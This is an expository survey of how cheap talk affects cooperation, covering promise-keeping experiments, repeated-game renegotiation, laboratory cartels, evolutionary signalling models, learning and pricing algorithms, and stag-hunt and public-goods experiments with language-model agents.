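The index is (7 − 6) / (8 − 5) = 0.33 for Susan and Roberto, who choose between high and low effort. It is 20/110 = 0.18 in Charness's game, so interests conflict more there. But across experiments, talk made more difference when interests conflicted more, possibly because people in milder dilemmas already cooperate without talking. Charness's result is therefore more likely due to the restricted messages than to the severity of the dilemma.

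### Why keep a promise?

Suppose Susan has promised high effort and Roberto is working hard. Slacking would gain her 1 point and cost him 2. She might keep her word because she would feel guilty about letting him down, and she might feel guiltier the more he was counting on her. If Roberto thinks she will work hard with probability q, he expects

7q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + 2q.

If Susan slacks, Roberto gets 5 points, which is 2q less than he expected. If she would give up g of her own points to spare him one point of disappointment, she keeps her promise when 2gq is greater than 1. With g = 1, she must think Roberto is more than 50% sure that she will keep it. On this account, her promise works by making her believe that he expects more.

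Susan might instead dislike breaking her word, whatever Roberto expects. If breaking it feels as bad as losing more than 1 point, high effort is her better choice in every case. Her dislike then has the same effect as an enforceable fine written into a contract with Roberto would.

Reciprocity works differently again. Suppose Susan and Roberto are both glad to work hard for someone who does the same, and that this is worth 2 points to each of them:

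| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Susan: high effort | 9, 9 | 5, 8 |
| Susan: low effort | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

The experimenter still pays Susan and Roberto according to a prisoner's dilemma, but the warmth they feel turns the game into a stag hunt. Each wants to work hard if at least 50% sure that the other will, so a message can coordinate them if it raises each player's confidence to that level. But Susan would send the same message even if she felt no warmth, because she gains 2 points if Roberto works hard.

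Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested the guilt explanation in *Promises and Partnership* (2006). Player A could take a safe $5 for each player or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 five times out of six. A selfish B would never roll. When B could first write A a message in B's own words, the share of Bs who chose to roll rose from under half to about two-thirds, and more As chose to trust B.

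Reciprocity of the stag-hunt kind can't explain why B's own message changed B's behaviour, because B's decision counted only if A had already chosen to trust, so B needed no reassurance about A. The Bs who rolled tended to think that A expected it of them, as the guilt explanation requires. However, people who intend to be kind may assume that others expect kindness. A promise also raises expectations and commits the speaker to keeping their word at the same time, which makes guilt hard to separate from the wish to keep a promise.

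In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008), Christoph Vanberg tested whether people keep promises because they gave their word or because they would feel guilty about disappointing their partner's expectations. Pairs of people exchanged messages, and then he gave some of them new partners. The person who had to decide knew about the switch and could read what someone else had promised the new partner. The new partner didn't know about the switch, and so had no reason to expect anything different. People kept their own promises more often than they kept a stranger's, although they thought their partners expected about as much in both cases. Giving one's word therefore matters in itself. The result doesn't rule out guilt as a further motive, because expectations were much the same in the cases Vanberg compared.

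Farrell and Rabin draw a similar conclusion from a bargaining experiment in which people who could talk gained more from trade than should be possible if everyone lied whenever it helped them.

Few people in Barcelona kept their word, perhaps because a letter marked on a slip does not feel like much of a promise. Honesty was also riskier there. B gave up $4 by rolling, whatever A did, whereas a sender in Charness's dilemma gave up 30 points by being honest if the receiver cooperated and 60 if the receiver defected, as nearly all did.

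People can use free conversation to make promises. Cooper and Kühn (2014) mention in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* that it may also make them feel part of a group or help them understand what they stand to gain together. Any of these effects could make people cooperate in a game where cooperation is not an equilibrium. This complicates experiments on repeated dilemmas, where cooperation can be an equilibrium.

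### Meeting again tomorrow

If Susan and Roberto work together every day, Roberto can respond tomorrow to what Susan does today. Suppose each values a point tomorrow at δ points today, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. (δ can also stand for the chance that there will be another day.) Both follow a trigger strategy, working hard until someone slacks and then slacking forever.

If Susan keeps to this, she earns 7 a day, worth 7/(1 − δ) in total. If she slacks today, she earns 8 now and 6 on every later day, worth 8 + 6δ/(1 − δ). She should keep working hard if

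7/(1 − δ) ≥ 8 + 6δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 7 ≥ 8 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. For example, hard work is worth 17.5 and cheating 17 at δ = 0.6, while hard work is worth 11.7 and cheating 12 at δ = 0.4. Both Roberto and Susan would also carry out the threat, because each does best by slacking once they expect the other to slack every day.

Repetition makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it, since slacking every day from the start is still an equilibrium. Suppose Susan is choosing between the trigger strategy and slacking every day, and thinks that Roberto will do one or the other. At δ = 0.6 these are her average daily payoffs, with later days discounted:

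| | Roberto: trigger strategy | Roberto: always slack |
|---|---|---|
| Susan: trigger strategy | 7 | 5.6 |
| Susan: always slack | 6.8 | 6 |

This is another stag hunt, and it arises from the monetary payoffs alone, without guilt or warmth. Susan should use the trigger strategy if she is at least two-thirds sure that Roberto will. In general, she must be at least (1 − δ)/δ sure, which means she must be certain at δ = 1/2 but only 11% sure at δ = 0.9. Talk can therefore help most when cooperation is an equilibrium but δ is low enough that players need a lot of confidence in each other to choose it.

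If Susan says, "I'll work hard as long as you do," her message is self-committing but not self-signaling, like the price-fixing proposal between two firms. Once Roberto believes her and adopts the trigger strategy, she averages 7 a day by keeping her word and 6.8 by slacking. But a Susan who plans to slack every day also gains from being believed, because she averages 6.8 instead of 6. A harsher punishment couldn't remove this temptation, because Susan can always secure 6 a day by slacking. Cooper and Kühn say that messages in collusion games are never self-signaling, so they require only that proposals be self-committing and compatible with each other.

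### The trouble with a second conversation

Suppose Susan slacks on Monday. Under the trigger strategy, both of them get 6 a day from Tuesday on, although they could still get 7. So on Monday evening she proposes that they forget it and start again. If talk was enough to get them to the better equilibrium in the first place, it should be enough now. Roberto agrees, since he would get a point a day less if he punished her.

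If Susan can foresee this on Monday morning, she will slack, because she gets 8 today and 7 on every later day. Roberto can foresee it too. The threat that supported their cooperation won't deter them if they will always agree to drop it, so being able to renegotiate should leave them worse off.

They could avoid this problem with a punishment that Roberto would enjoy. Anyone who slacks would have to work hard for a day while the other slacks, and then both would return to high effort. Roberto earns 8 on the day Susan is punished, so he doesn't want to skip it. If Susan cheats, she gains 1 point today and loses 2 tomorrow, so she doesn't benefit if δ is at least 1/2. Refusing the punishment also gains her 1 point and loses her 2 the next day, because she still has to go through with it. Cooper and Kühn note that players have more room to collude when the available punishments favour one player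 over the other like this.

For their own experiment they chose a game without such punishments, so that theory would give a sharp prediction. Two sellers each set a low, medium or high price, twice. The first time, both earn 60 if both choose high, and a seller who undercuts a high price with a medium one earns 114. The second time, matching prices earn each seller 30 at low, 90 at medium and 120 at high, and all three are equilibria. A seller therefore faces these totals:

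| First price | What both do the second time | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | High | 60 + 120 = 180 |
| Undercut a high price | High | 114 + 120 = 234 |
| Undercut a high price | Medium | 114 + 90 = 204 |
| Undercut a high price | Low | 114 + 30 = 144 |

Only the threat of the low price makes undercutting unprofitable. But both sellers earn 90 more at the high price than at the low one, so if they can talk again before the second choice, they should agree not to carry out the threat.

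People played many of these two-step games, with a new, randomly chosen partner for each. They began without communication, and collusion soon collapsed. Cooper and Kühn then let different groups talk in different ways:

- Some could announce only the prices they meant to charge first. Collusion rose and then collapsed again.
- Others could also choose from a menu of punishments for cheating. Collusion still collapsed.
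- A third set could chat freely before the game. Collusion rose and declined, but then recovered, and by the end it was back at its early high level.
- A fourth could chat freely before the game and again between the two choices. They colluded most of all, and their collusion never declined.

In the chats before the game, credible threats reduced cheating the most. A player who sent a credible threat, meaning one harsh enough to make cheating unprofitable, was an estimated 40 percent less likely to cheat, and a player who received one was 26 percent less likely. Sending a promise lowered the sender's cheating by 19 percent but had no such effect on the receiver. The players chose what to write, so people who meant to cooperate may also have been more willing to make threats. But cheating usually earned more than keeping an agreement, and it earned less when someone had made a credible threat,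 which suggests that the threats worked by changing the players' incentives.

The menu failed for a related reason. People used it to threaten one another, but the punishments they chose were too mild to deter anyone. It is unclear why they made this mistake with a menu but not in conversation. Crawford (2017) argues in *Non-Equilibrium Strategic Thinking and the Role of Abstract or Natural-Language Communication* that free dialogue is generally far more effective than fixed messages, and that game theory has no adequate model of the difference. He imagines a long relationship in which one partner breaks what the other took to be an agreement. Without words, the injured partner can only retaliate and hope the other understands why. Talking lets them find out whether they had understood the agreement the same way.

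The fourth group's results contradict the prediction about renegotiation. Its members did try to avoid punishing each other, with some success, and cheats lost less money than in any other group that could talk. But people also used the second chat to scold partners who had cheated them, "with high frequency and great enthusiasm". Cooper and Kühn think these scoldings deterred cheating in place of the lost money. If so, the theory correctly predicted that renegotiation would weaken the threat of punishment, but it wrongly assumed that people don't mind being scolded. Players who really didn't mind would provide a fairer test of the theory.

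### Laboratory markets

In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (2012), Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann compared laboratory markets with different numbers of sellers, with and without chat. Sellers earned more when they could talk, whatever their number, and the gain was largest in medium-sized markets. In small markets, sellers can often keep prices high without talking, so chat adds less. Sellers used the chat to agree on prices and settle quarrels, and they kept colluding after the experimenters switched it off. Their continued collusion fits the idea of talk as a coordination device, because sellers who share an understanding don't need to keep restating it.

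What sellers say also matters. Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen (2020), in *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion*, used machine learning to sort the chats of laboratory firms and see how the threat of sanctions changes what they say. Evidence from such markets suggests that an agreement to meet is already a sign that prices will rise, but that the talk itself raises them only if it is very explicit about how the cartel plans to behave. Prices don't rise if a firm expressly distances itself from the conversation.

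Who hears a message can also matter. In *Communication in Vertical Markets* (Möllers, Normann and Snyder, 2016), a single supplier sells to two competing shops. The supplier wants to keep the total quantity low and the price high, but once one shop has paid for a scarce product, the supplier is tempted to sell more to the other. Each shop therefore hesitates to pay a high price. Private chats between the supplier and each shop moved the quantity about halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When all three could chat together, the quantity reached the monopoly level. An open conversation lets each shop see what the supplier has told its rival.

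### When honest players look like cheats

So far, everyone has been able to see who cheated. Suppose instead that Susan and Roberto each misread the other's effort 5% of the time. Even if both always work hard, at least one will seem to have slacked on nearly 10% of days. With the trigger strategy, their cooperation would last about ten days on average. If neither knows what the other saw, Roberto's justified retaliation also looks to Susan like unprovoked cheating.

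Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, studied how talk helps in such conditions. Some players saw their partners' choices accurately, while others saw noisy signals, either public or private. Talk before play made players surer of each other and produced very high cooperation at the start. This was enough to keep cooperation high when players could see each other's choices. With noisy signals, they also needed to talk during the game, since talk beforehand can settle which equilibrium to aim for but can't clear up misunderstandings that arise later.

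But more communication doesn't always help. In *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas*, Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2010) had strangers make public statements before each play of an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some forms of communication failed to increase cooperation and sometimes reduced it. Cooperation fell even when people could publicly bind themselves to an action, perhaps because a repeated dilemma calls for a conditional plan. Someone who commits to cooperating today hasn't said what they will do tomorrow or how they will respond if a partner cheats.

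The benefit of repeated talk may also depend on the partner. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) had people play the repeated dilemma with an AI system and compared the results with data on 108 people from Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment. Cooperation with the AI system started at a similar level but then plateaued, while pairs of people went on to cooperate almost completely. Talking throughout the game substantially raised cooperation between people but had no detectable effect on cooperation with the AI system.

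The players' strategies differed in the same direction. With talk only at the start, people facing the AI system favoured the trigger strategy, in which a player never cooperates again after the partner defects. People facing each other moved towards tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the partner's last move and so resumes cooperating once the partner does. With continued talk, many people facing each other stopped punishing and simply cooperated, while people facing the AI system settled on no common strategy. The data for human and AI partners come from separate experiments, so something besides the partner may account for part of the difference.

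## Simulations: evolving populations and agents trained by reinforcement

Simulated agents can start with no language, unlike people in laboratory experiments, who already know what "I intend to choose A" means. The agents send arbitrary signals, and strategies that earn more become more common, whether or not any agent understands why. If such agents come to coordinate through their signals, then signals can acquire meaning from payoffs alone.

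In a typical evolutionary model, agents from a large population meet in random pairs and play a game. Successful strategies spread because the agents who use them have more offspring or because other agents copy them. Now and then a mutant appears with a different strategy. A population is stable if a small group of mutants can't spread in it.

In *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms considers partners with no reason to deceive each other. A sender sees which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and picks one of two acts, and both players gain if the act suits the state. If the states are equally likely, every equilibrium without a working code is unstable. Evolution therefore produces a code, and chance determines which signal goes with which state.

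But if one state holds 90% of the time, a receiver who ignores the signal and always picks the act for that state is right 90% of the time. The population can get stuck with receivers doing this and senders conveying nothing, so common interests don't guarantee that a language will evolve.

### The secret handshake

A population of rabbit hunters gets stuck because a few mutants who hunt stag will die out. With Artemis and Calliope's payoffs, stag hunters do better than rabbit hunters only if they already make up more than 7/8 of the population.

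The economist Arthur Robson found a way round this in 1990, in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*. His mutants use a free signal, which could be a whistle:

1. Everyone hunts rabbits in silence and earns 7.
2. A few mutants appear who whistle before each hunt.
3. A mutant hunts stag with anyone who whistles back, and rabbits with everyone else.
4. Mutants earn 7 with silent partners and 9 with each other. If their share of the population is h, they average 7 + 2h, while the silent hunters still average 7.
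5. The mutants spread until everyone whistles and hunts stag.

The whistle lets the mutants cooperate with each other without taking any risk with the silent hunters, so they don't need to make up 7/8 of the population first. Economists call this the secret handshake. According to *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), it works if the existing population either doesn't see the mutants' message or doesn't benefit from seeing it. The silent hunters may well hear the whistle, but the whistler hunts rabbits with them anyway, so they can't do better than hunt rabbits too.

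The same mutants can invade a population of slackers in Susan and Roberto's prisoner's dilemma. They work hard with anyone who whistles and slack with everyone else, so they average 6 + h while the slackers average 6. The outcome then depends on mimics, who whistle but then hunt rabbits or slack. The table gives the payoff to the agent in each row.

| | Stag hunt: silent partner | Stag hunt: handshaker | Stag hunt: mimic | Dilemma: silent partner | Dilemma: handshaker | Dilemma: mimic |
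|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent agent | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Handshaker | 7 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Mimic | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

Once everyone in the stag hunt is a handshaker, a mimic earns 8 while the others earn 9, so mimics can't spread. In the dilemma, a mimic earns 8 while the others earn 7, so mimics take over and soon everyone whistles and slacks. Robson concluded that a population could reach the better outcome of a one-shot dilemma only temporarily. He thought cooperation was ultimately inevitable in a repeated dilemma, where mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium.

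A mimic in the stag hunt gains when her partner believes the whistle, because she then earns 8 rather than 7. Aumann concluded from this incentive that such messages are worthless. But the gain doesn't help her spread, because the honest whistlers around her earn 9. This result supports Farrell's view that it is enough for a message to be self-committing.

That conclusion depends on handshakers appearing before mimics. Let h and m be the shares of handshakers and mimics in the population. Both types do equally well with silent partners, but a handshaker gets 9h from whistlers, while a mimic gets 8h + 7m. Handshakers therefore do better only if they outnumber mimics by more than seven to one. This is the earlier 7/8 threshold, now applied only to the agents who whistle. If mutation keeps producing mimics as fast as handshakers, the handshake may never spread.

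*Observations on Cooperation* (2020) describes how, once everybody whistles and slacks, mutants who slack without whistling can spread until nobody whistles, and a new handshake can then begin. But if players also see at least two of their partner's past actions, and slacking gains more against a slacker than against a hard worker, adding free signals leaves cooperation as the only stable outcome.

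### When every word is already in use

A handshake works only with a signal that others aren't using. Suppose the rabbit hunters whistle half the time, at random. A mutant who always whistles and hunts stag with whistlers gets 0 from half the population and 7 from the other half, so she averages 3.5 and dies out. Babbling therefore protects a bad equilibrium as long as the population keeps using every available signal.

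In *An Evolutionary Approach to Pre-Play Communication*, Kim and Sobel (1995) found conditions under which this protection fails. In their model, agents sometimes get a chance to switch strategies, and any strategy that does at least as well as the worst one in use may enter the population. When signals have no effect, a strategy that avoids one of them does as well as any other. The population can therefore drift until nobody uses that signal, which leaves it free for a handshake.

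Kim and Sobel showed that when the players' interests don't conflict, as in the stag hunt, only the efficient outcome is stable. When interests do conflict, as Pat's and Chris's do, many payoffs are typically stable, although the population keeps returning to every efficient one.

Without signals, the prediction for Artemis and Calliope is the opposite. Heller and Kuzmics cite earlier work showing that a population whose members make rare but persistent errors settles, in the very long run, on the risk-dominant equilibrium, which here is hunting rabbits. These results concern what happens eventually, and a large population with many signals might babble for a very long time before a signal fell out of use.

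Signals also matter before a population reaches equilibrium. In *Signals, Evolution and the Explanatory Power of Transient Information* (2002), Skyrms found that free signals greatly changed the basins of attraction in a stag hunt and a bargaining game. A basin of attraction is the set of starting populations from which evolution reaches a given equilibrium. In the handshake example, the whistle is informative while the mutants are spreading, because it identifies the stag hunters. Once everyone whistles and hunts stag, it carries no information, so someone who saw only the final population might conclude that it had never mattered.

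A slight preference for honesty can free up a message without random drift. Demichelis and Weibull (2008), in *Language, Meaning, and Games*, assume that messages already have agreed meanings and that players prefer to be honest, but only when lying would gain them nothing. Rabbit hunters who ignore what they hear gain nothing by lying, so they should all say "rabbits". That leaves "stag" available as a handshake. When both players speak, only the efficient outcome is stable.

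This result depends on the preference being a pure tie-breaker. Heller (2014), in a comment on *Language, Meaning, and Games*, attributes it to a discontinuity in the players' preferences rather than to a small penalty for lying. Suppose lying feels as bad as losing 0.1 points. A mutant who says "stag" and then hunts rabbits with an ordinary rabbit hunter has lied. Mutants average 7 + 2h − 0.1(1 − h), which is above 7 only if their share of the population, h, exceeds about 5%. A smaller group dies out, so a real dislike of lying, however slight, can protect the worse equilibrium.

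### Cooperators and mimics chasing each other

In a dilemma, cooperators can stay ahead of mimics for a while by changing their signal. Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms (2011), in *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation*, calculated how much time a finite population spends in each state when agents can send signals with no preset meaning. Cooperators did better when more signals were available. A few mimics can destroy cooperation when there is only one signal besides silence, but with dozens of signals, cooperators have a better chance of finding one that the mimics haven't learned.

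Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, also found that when using the handshake lowered a player's payoff, cooperation still occurred part of the time as mutation became extremely rare. In simulations with more frequent mutation, it could last for long periods. Cooperation generally lasted longer when mutual cooperation had a much higher payoff than mutual defection and players gained little by cheating. In some cases, though, raising the reward for cheating increased cooperation.

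In *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026) simulated 1,800 agents who could send 100 different signals. Each agent inherited a probability of sending each signal and a rule for responding to it. Sending a signal cost between 0 and 0.5 points, in games where payoffs ran from 0 to 5, so the signals were not strictly cheap talk.

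In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation survived but defection remained more common. In most meetings one agent cooperated and the other exploited it, while mutual cooperation was comparatively rare. Signals worked best soon after they appeared, before many defectors exploited them, so the population kept moving to new ones. To check this explanation, Abolhasani and colleagues wrote simplified equations that tracked only how common each signal was and how often agents cooperated with it. Cooperation in the dilemma died out in those equations, but survived when they added a temporary advantage for rare signals.

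In the stag hunt, nearly everyone cooperated and the population settled on a few cheap signals. This is weaker evidence that signals help than it looks, because cooperating is the better choice in this game once an agent is more than 1/3 sure that its partner will cooperate. A partner choosing at random would cooperate half the time, which is already above that threshold, so the population might well have learned to cooperate without signals. Artemis and Calliope's game, with its threshold of 7/8, would be a much harder test.

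### Neighbours, missing strategies and mutation rates

Real agents don't usually meet at random. If they play with their neighbours and copy the successful ones, cooperators can form clusters and mainly benefit each other. Biologists call this network reciprocity. In *Talking to Neighbors*, Zollman found that adding spatial structure to a stag hunt with signals produced very different results from earlier models.

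A group of researchers has recently applied the idea to dilemmas. In their model, each agent either signals an intention to cooperate or stays silent, and may respond differently to signals and to silence. That gives eight possible strategies, of which five matter most here:

| Strategy | Signals? | If the partner signals | If the partner is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | Yes | Cooperates | Cooperates |
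| Conditional cooperator | Yes | Cooperates | Defects |
| Liar | Yes | Defects | Defects |
| Suspicious cooperator | No | Defects | Cooperates |
| Silent defector | No | Defects | Defects |

The conditional cooperator uses Robson's handshake, sending a signal and cooperating only with agents that send it too. The suspicious cooperator stays silent and cooperates only with other silent agents, which makes sense once the rest of the population has learned to signal.

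The model subtracts a "reasoning cost" from the payoff of every agent except unconditional cooperators and silent defectors. Signalling itself doesn't reduce an agent's payoff, but an agent who signals and then defects incurs the reasoning cost, while an honest unconditional cooperator doesn't. The model is therefore a little like Sobel's almost-cheap talk, although conditional cooperators also incur the cost.

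*Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) used four of the model's eight strategies, leaving out the suspicious cooperator and three rarer ones. Talk supported cooperation when agents were arranged on a lattice, but hardly at all when they met at random. Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2025) then ran the model with all eight strategies in *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*. Agents who met at random still mostly defected, but on the lattice cooperation survived in considerably harsher dilemmas than before.

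Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of payoff to give its partner a larger benefit. With four strategies, cooperation declined rapidly once the benefit fell below about 7.7, while with eight it lasted until the benefit fell to about 4.3. The benefit in Susan and Roberto's game is only 2, so their dilemma is much harsher than those in which cooperation lasted, even with eight strategies.

The extra strategies helped cooperation through a cycle. When the dilemma was very weak and reasoning fairly cheap, it went as follows:

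1. Conditional cooperators invade the silent defectors, because they cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else.
2. Unconditional cooperators replace them. With few defectors left, there is little reason to pay for caution.
3. Suspicious cooperators exploit the unconditional cooperators, who cooperate with anyone, while cooperating among themselves.
4. Silent defectors exploit the suspicious cooperators, who trust silence, and the cycle begins again.

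In a stronger dilemma, an intermediate penalty for reasoning produced a cycle less favorable to cooperation. Liars exploited the conditional cooperators, and then silent defectors displaced the liars because they avoided the penalty. Cooperation was higher when the penalty was either lower, so that many strategies could coexist, or somewhat higher, so that liars couldn't survive.

Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, varied how often agents tried a random strategy instead of copying a neighbour. With 2,500 agents on lattices, small-world networks and random networks, average cooperation peaked at a rate of about one random trial per thousand updates. At a rate of one in ten thousand, a rare group of conditional cooperators could set off a surge in cooperation, but it collapsed into a long period of defection. At a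 rate of one in a hundred or more, agents trying random strategies broke up these groups before they could grow.

A little exploration didn't help everywhere. Cooperation barely rose when everyone could meet everyone. On scale-free networks, where a few agents have a great many links, cooperation was nearly perfect without exploration and fell as exploration increased. Exploration also didn't restore cooperation when the dilemma was strong or reasoning was very costly. The agents always perceived signals correctly, so the results don't cover unreliable messages.

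Abolhasani and colleagues found some cooperation in a dilemma even when agents met at random, while Song and colleagues mostly did not. The two models differ in many ways, but agents in the first had 100 signals, while those in the second could only send one signal or stay silent. The difference in cooperation is what we would expect if Santos and colleagues are right that a variety of signals helps cooperators.

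A simulation can establish that an outcome follows from its assumptions, but other evidence is needed to show which assumptions fit a real population. Here the outcome changes with the number of signals, the strategies available, the mutation rate and who meets whom. The three lattice studies also use versions of the same model and have overlapping authors, so they aren't three independent confirmations.

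### Agents that learn from reward

In reinforcement learning, an individual agent tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that brought a reward. When two such agents begin without a language, the listener may learn to ignore the speaker's random signals, and they end up babbling even if both would gain from a shared code.

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained pairs of agents to divide a set of items when each knew only what the items were worth to itself. The agents could make concrete proposals, which took effect if the partner accepted, and exchange strings of arbitrary symbols, which were cheap talk. Agents rewarded only for their own share learned to bargain through proposals but did not learn to use the symbols effectively. When the researchers rewarded both agents for their joint total, the agents learned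 to use the symbols to find a good division.

Rewarding the joint total removes the conflict of interest, so this looks like Kim and Sobel's result in another setting. Cao and colleagues suggested that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge, but *Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) showed that agents whose interests partly conflict can also learn to communicate. The paper varied how far the speaker's and listener's interests diverged in a game, and agents trained with standard algorithms communicated more as their interests came closer together. Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts the same pattern for rational players.

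Noukhovitch and colleagues also returned to the negotiation game. They found that communication emerged only if both agents benefited from it, and that a slight change to the game allowed self-interested agents to communicate. The earlier failure was therefore due partly to that particular game, not to self-interest alone.

It can be hard to tell whether agents are communicating. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained agents on simple games with a message channel. An agent's messages predicted what it would do next but had no effect on what the other agent did. The same neural network produced an agent's message and its action, so the two could be related just because they depended on the same internal calculations.

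Lowe and colleagues distinguish between signals that carry information and signals that change the listener's behaviour. A researcher can test for the second kind by changing the message and seeing whether the listener acts differently. An agent's truthful announcement isn't evidence of coordination if its partner would have acted the same way without it.

These agents were inventing a code from scratch. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) avoided that difficulty in *Cooperating with machines* by giving a learning algorithm a fixed set of English phrases, which it could use during repeated games to propose plans, make threats and comment on its partner's actions. It cooperated with people about as well as people cooperated with each other. Its partners already understood the phrases, and because the games were repeated, cooperation could be in both players' interests. *Playing Against the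 Machine* found that talk did not help a newer AI system in this way.

### Pricing algorithms with no messages

Learning agents can sometimes reach a profitable arrangement without a message channel. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had algorithms compete as sellers in a simulated market, without programming them to collude. Each algorithm kept an estimate of the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the prices in the previous period. It usually charged the price with the highest estimate and sometimes experimented.

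Pairs of sellers typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that full collusion would have brought them over competition. When the researchers made one seller cut its price, its rival cut prices too, and then both gradually raised their prices again. This looks like the temporary punishment that can sustain cooperation in a repeated dilemma. A price cut can also convey displeasure, but it isn't cheap talk, because it directly affects both sellers' profits.

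Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to learned collusion. The algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of periods or more to settle down, far longer than most firms could wait if they changed prices daily. The outcome also depends heavily on the learning rule. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms learned only about the price they had just charged. The algorithms in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) also calculated what they would have earned at other prices, and they moved towards competitive prices.

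Abada and Lambin (2023) argue in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* that algorithms may keep prices high because they haven't explored enough to learn that undercutting would be profitable. If so, the high prices are a mistake that better algorithms would correct.

Better algorithms might not restore competition. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) analyse a seller whose algorithm learns to do at least about as well, over time, as any single fixed price would have done. Its rival chooses prices to maximise its own revenue against that algorithm. Neither strategy contains a threat, yet prices can approach the monopoly level. A regulator would find no agreement in these sellers' records and no plan to punish price cuts in their code.

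## Experiments with language models: does talk change what they play?

A large language model (LLM) can interpret "I'll hunt stag" because it was trained on an enormous amount of human text, so it doesn't have to invent a code as the simulated agents did. To have a model play a game, researchers describe the game in a written prompt, ask for a message and then a move, and add the results to the next prompt. They can also change one sentence of the prompt and run the same game again.

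But the model's training data may include the game theory too. Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) records models' private reasoning in a game where each agent could attack or do nothing. GPT-5's reasoning described attacking as the "maximin, risk-dominant choice", and Gemini's included a plan to use backward induction. A model that recognises a stag hunt may also draw on training text about how talking is supposed to help. An experiment could then measure the effect of that text rather than how the model responds to a partner.

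It is also unclear whether these agents try to maximise their payoffs. Experimenters pay people according to the payoff table, but they can only instruct a model to maximise its score, and its training may lead it to do something else. *Playing Against the Machine* cites findings that LLMs cooperate in dilemmas much more than people do, and that the size of the reward and the chance of another round have little effect on how they play. If changing the payoffs hardly changes what an agent does, the equilibria of the payoff table will predict its behaviour poorly.

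### One word before the hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four agents play a stag hunt for three rounds. Each agent earned 10 if all four hunted stag. If anyone hunted hare, the hare hunters earned 3 and the stag hunters got nothing. An agent should therefore hunt stag if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the other three all will. If it treats their choices as independent, it must be about 67% sure of each, since 0.67³ is roughly 0.3.

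In one version, each agent could first broadcast a single word. The agents ran on Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models.

| Group | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs, each from one model family | 52.2% | 100% |

The agents quickly settled on the obvious word, "stag", which made up 73% of messages in rounds where they cooperated. Some agents tried "together" or "cooperate", which worked less well, perhaps because neither word names an action.

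Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that models from the same family coordinate better without talking because similar training gives them similar tendencies. The mix of families in each group might also explain the result. Suppose one of the four families always hunts hare when it can't talk, and the others always hunt stag. Every group containing all four families would then fail, but about half of the groups drawn from two families would succeed, because three of the six possible pairs leave out the hare-hunting family. Separating these explanations would require results for each pairing and for groups made up entirely of one model.

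The two versions of the game also had different instructions, although both prompts identified it as a stag hunt. Agents without messages were asked to consider "the risk of coordination failure". Those with messages were asked to send a word that would help them coordinate, and later to consider whether the words they received signalled cooperation or a trick. Some of the jump from 0% to 96.7% may therefore come from the instructions.

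The result also doesn't test Aumann's argument. A hare hunter here earns 3 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by persuading them to hunt stag. Cooper and colleagues' Game I had the same feature, and two-way talk worked very well when people played it. Clark and colleagues' Game II would be a harder test.

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (*Byzantine Cheap Talk*, 2026) later ran the game for five rounds with the same four models and nearly the same prompts. With one-word messages, all four agents hunted stag in 77% of rounds. Individual agents chose stag 98% of the time in the first round and 85% in the fifth. Talk still led most groups to hunt stag, but less reliably than the earlier figure suggests.

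### More contributions, lower earnings

Madmoun and Lahlou also tried one-word messages in a public goods game. In each of ten rounds, four agents received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so an agent got back only 0.4 of each token it contributed. After seeing the contributions, agents could spend tokens to punish each other, and each token spent took three from the target.

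Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. If the percentages are shares of the agents' tokens, the average payoff before punishment would have been about 258 tokens without messages and 285 with them. Punishment must then have lowered it by about 73 tokens without messages and 158 with them. Exploitation can't explain the lower average, because it only moves tokens from one agent to another.

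Madmoun and Lahlou report that agents who signalled cooperation became targets of exploitation and punishment. Talk apparently led agents to give more, but didn't settle how to treat those who gave less. An agent would have earned 200 tokens if nobody had contributed or punished. The size of the loss is uncertain because, in another part of the study, agents playing what appears to be the same game without messages averaged 211.7 tokens, 27 more than in this comparison.

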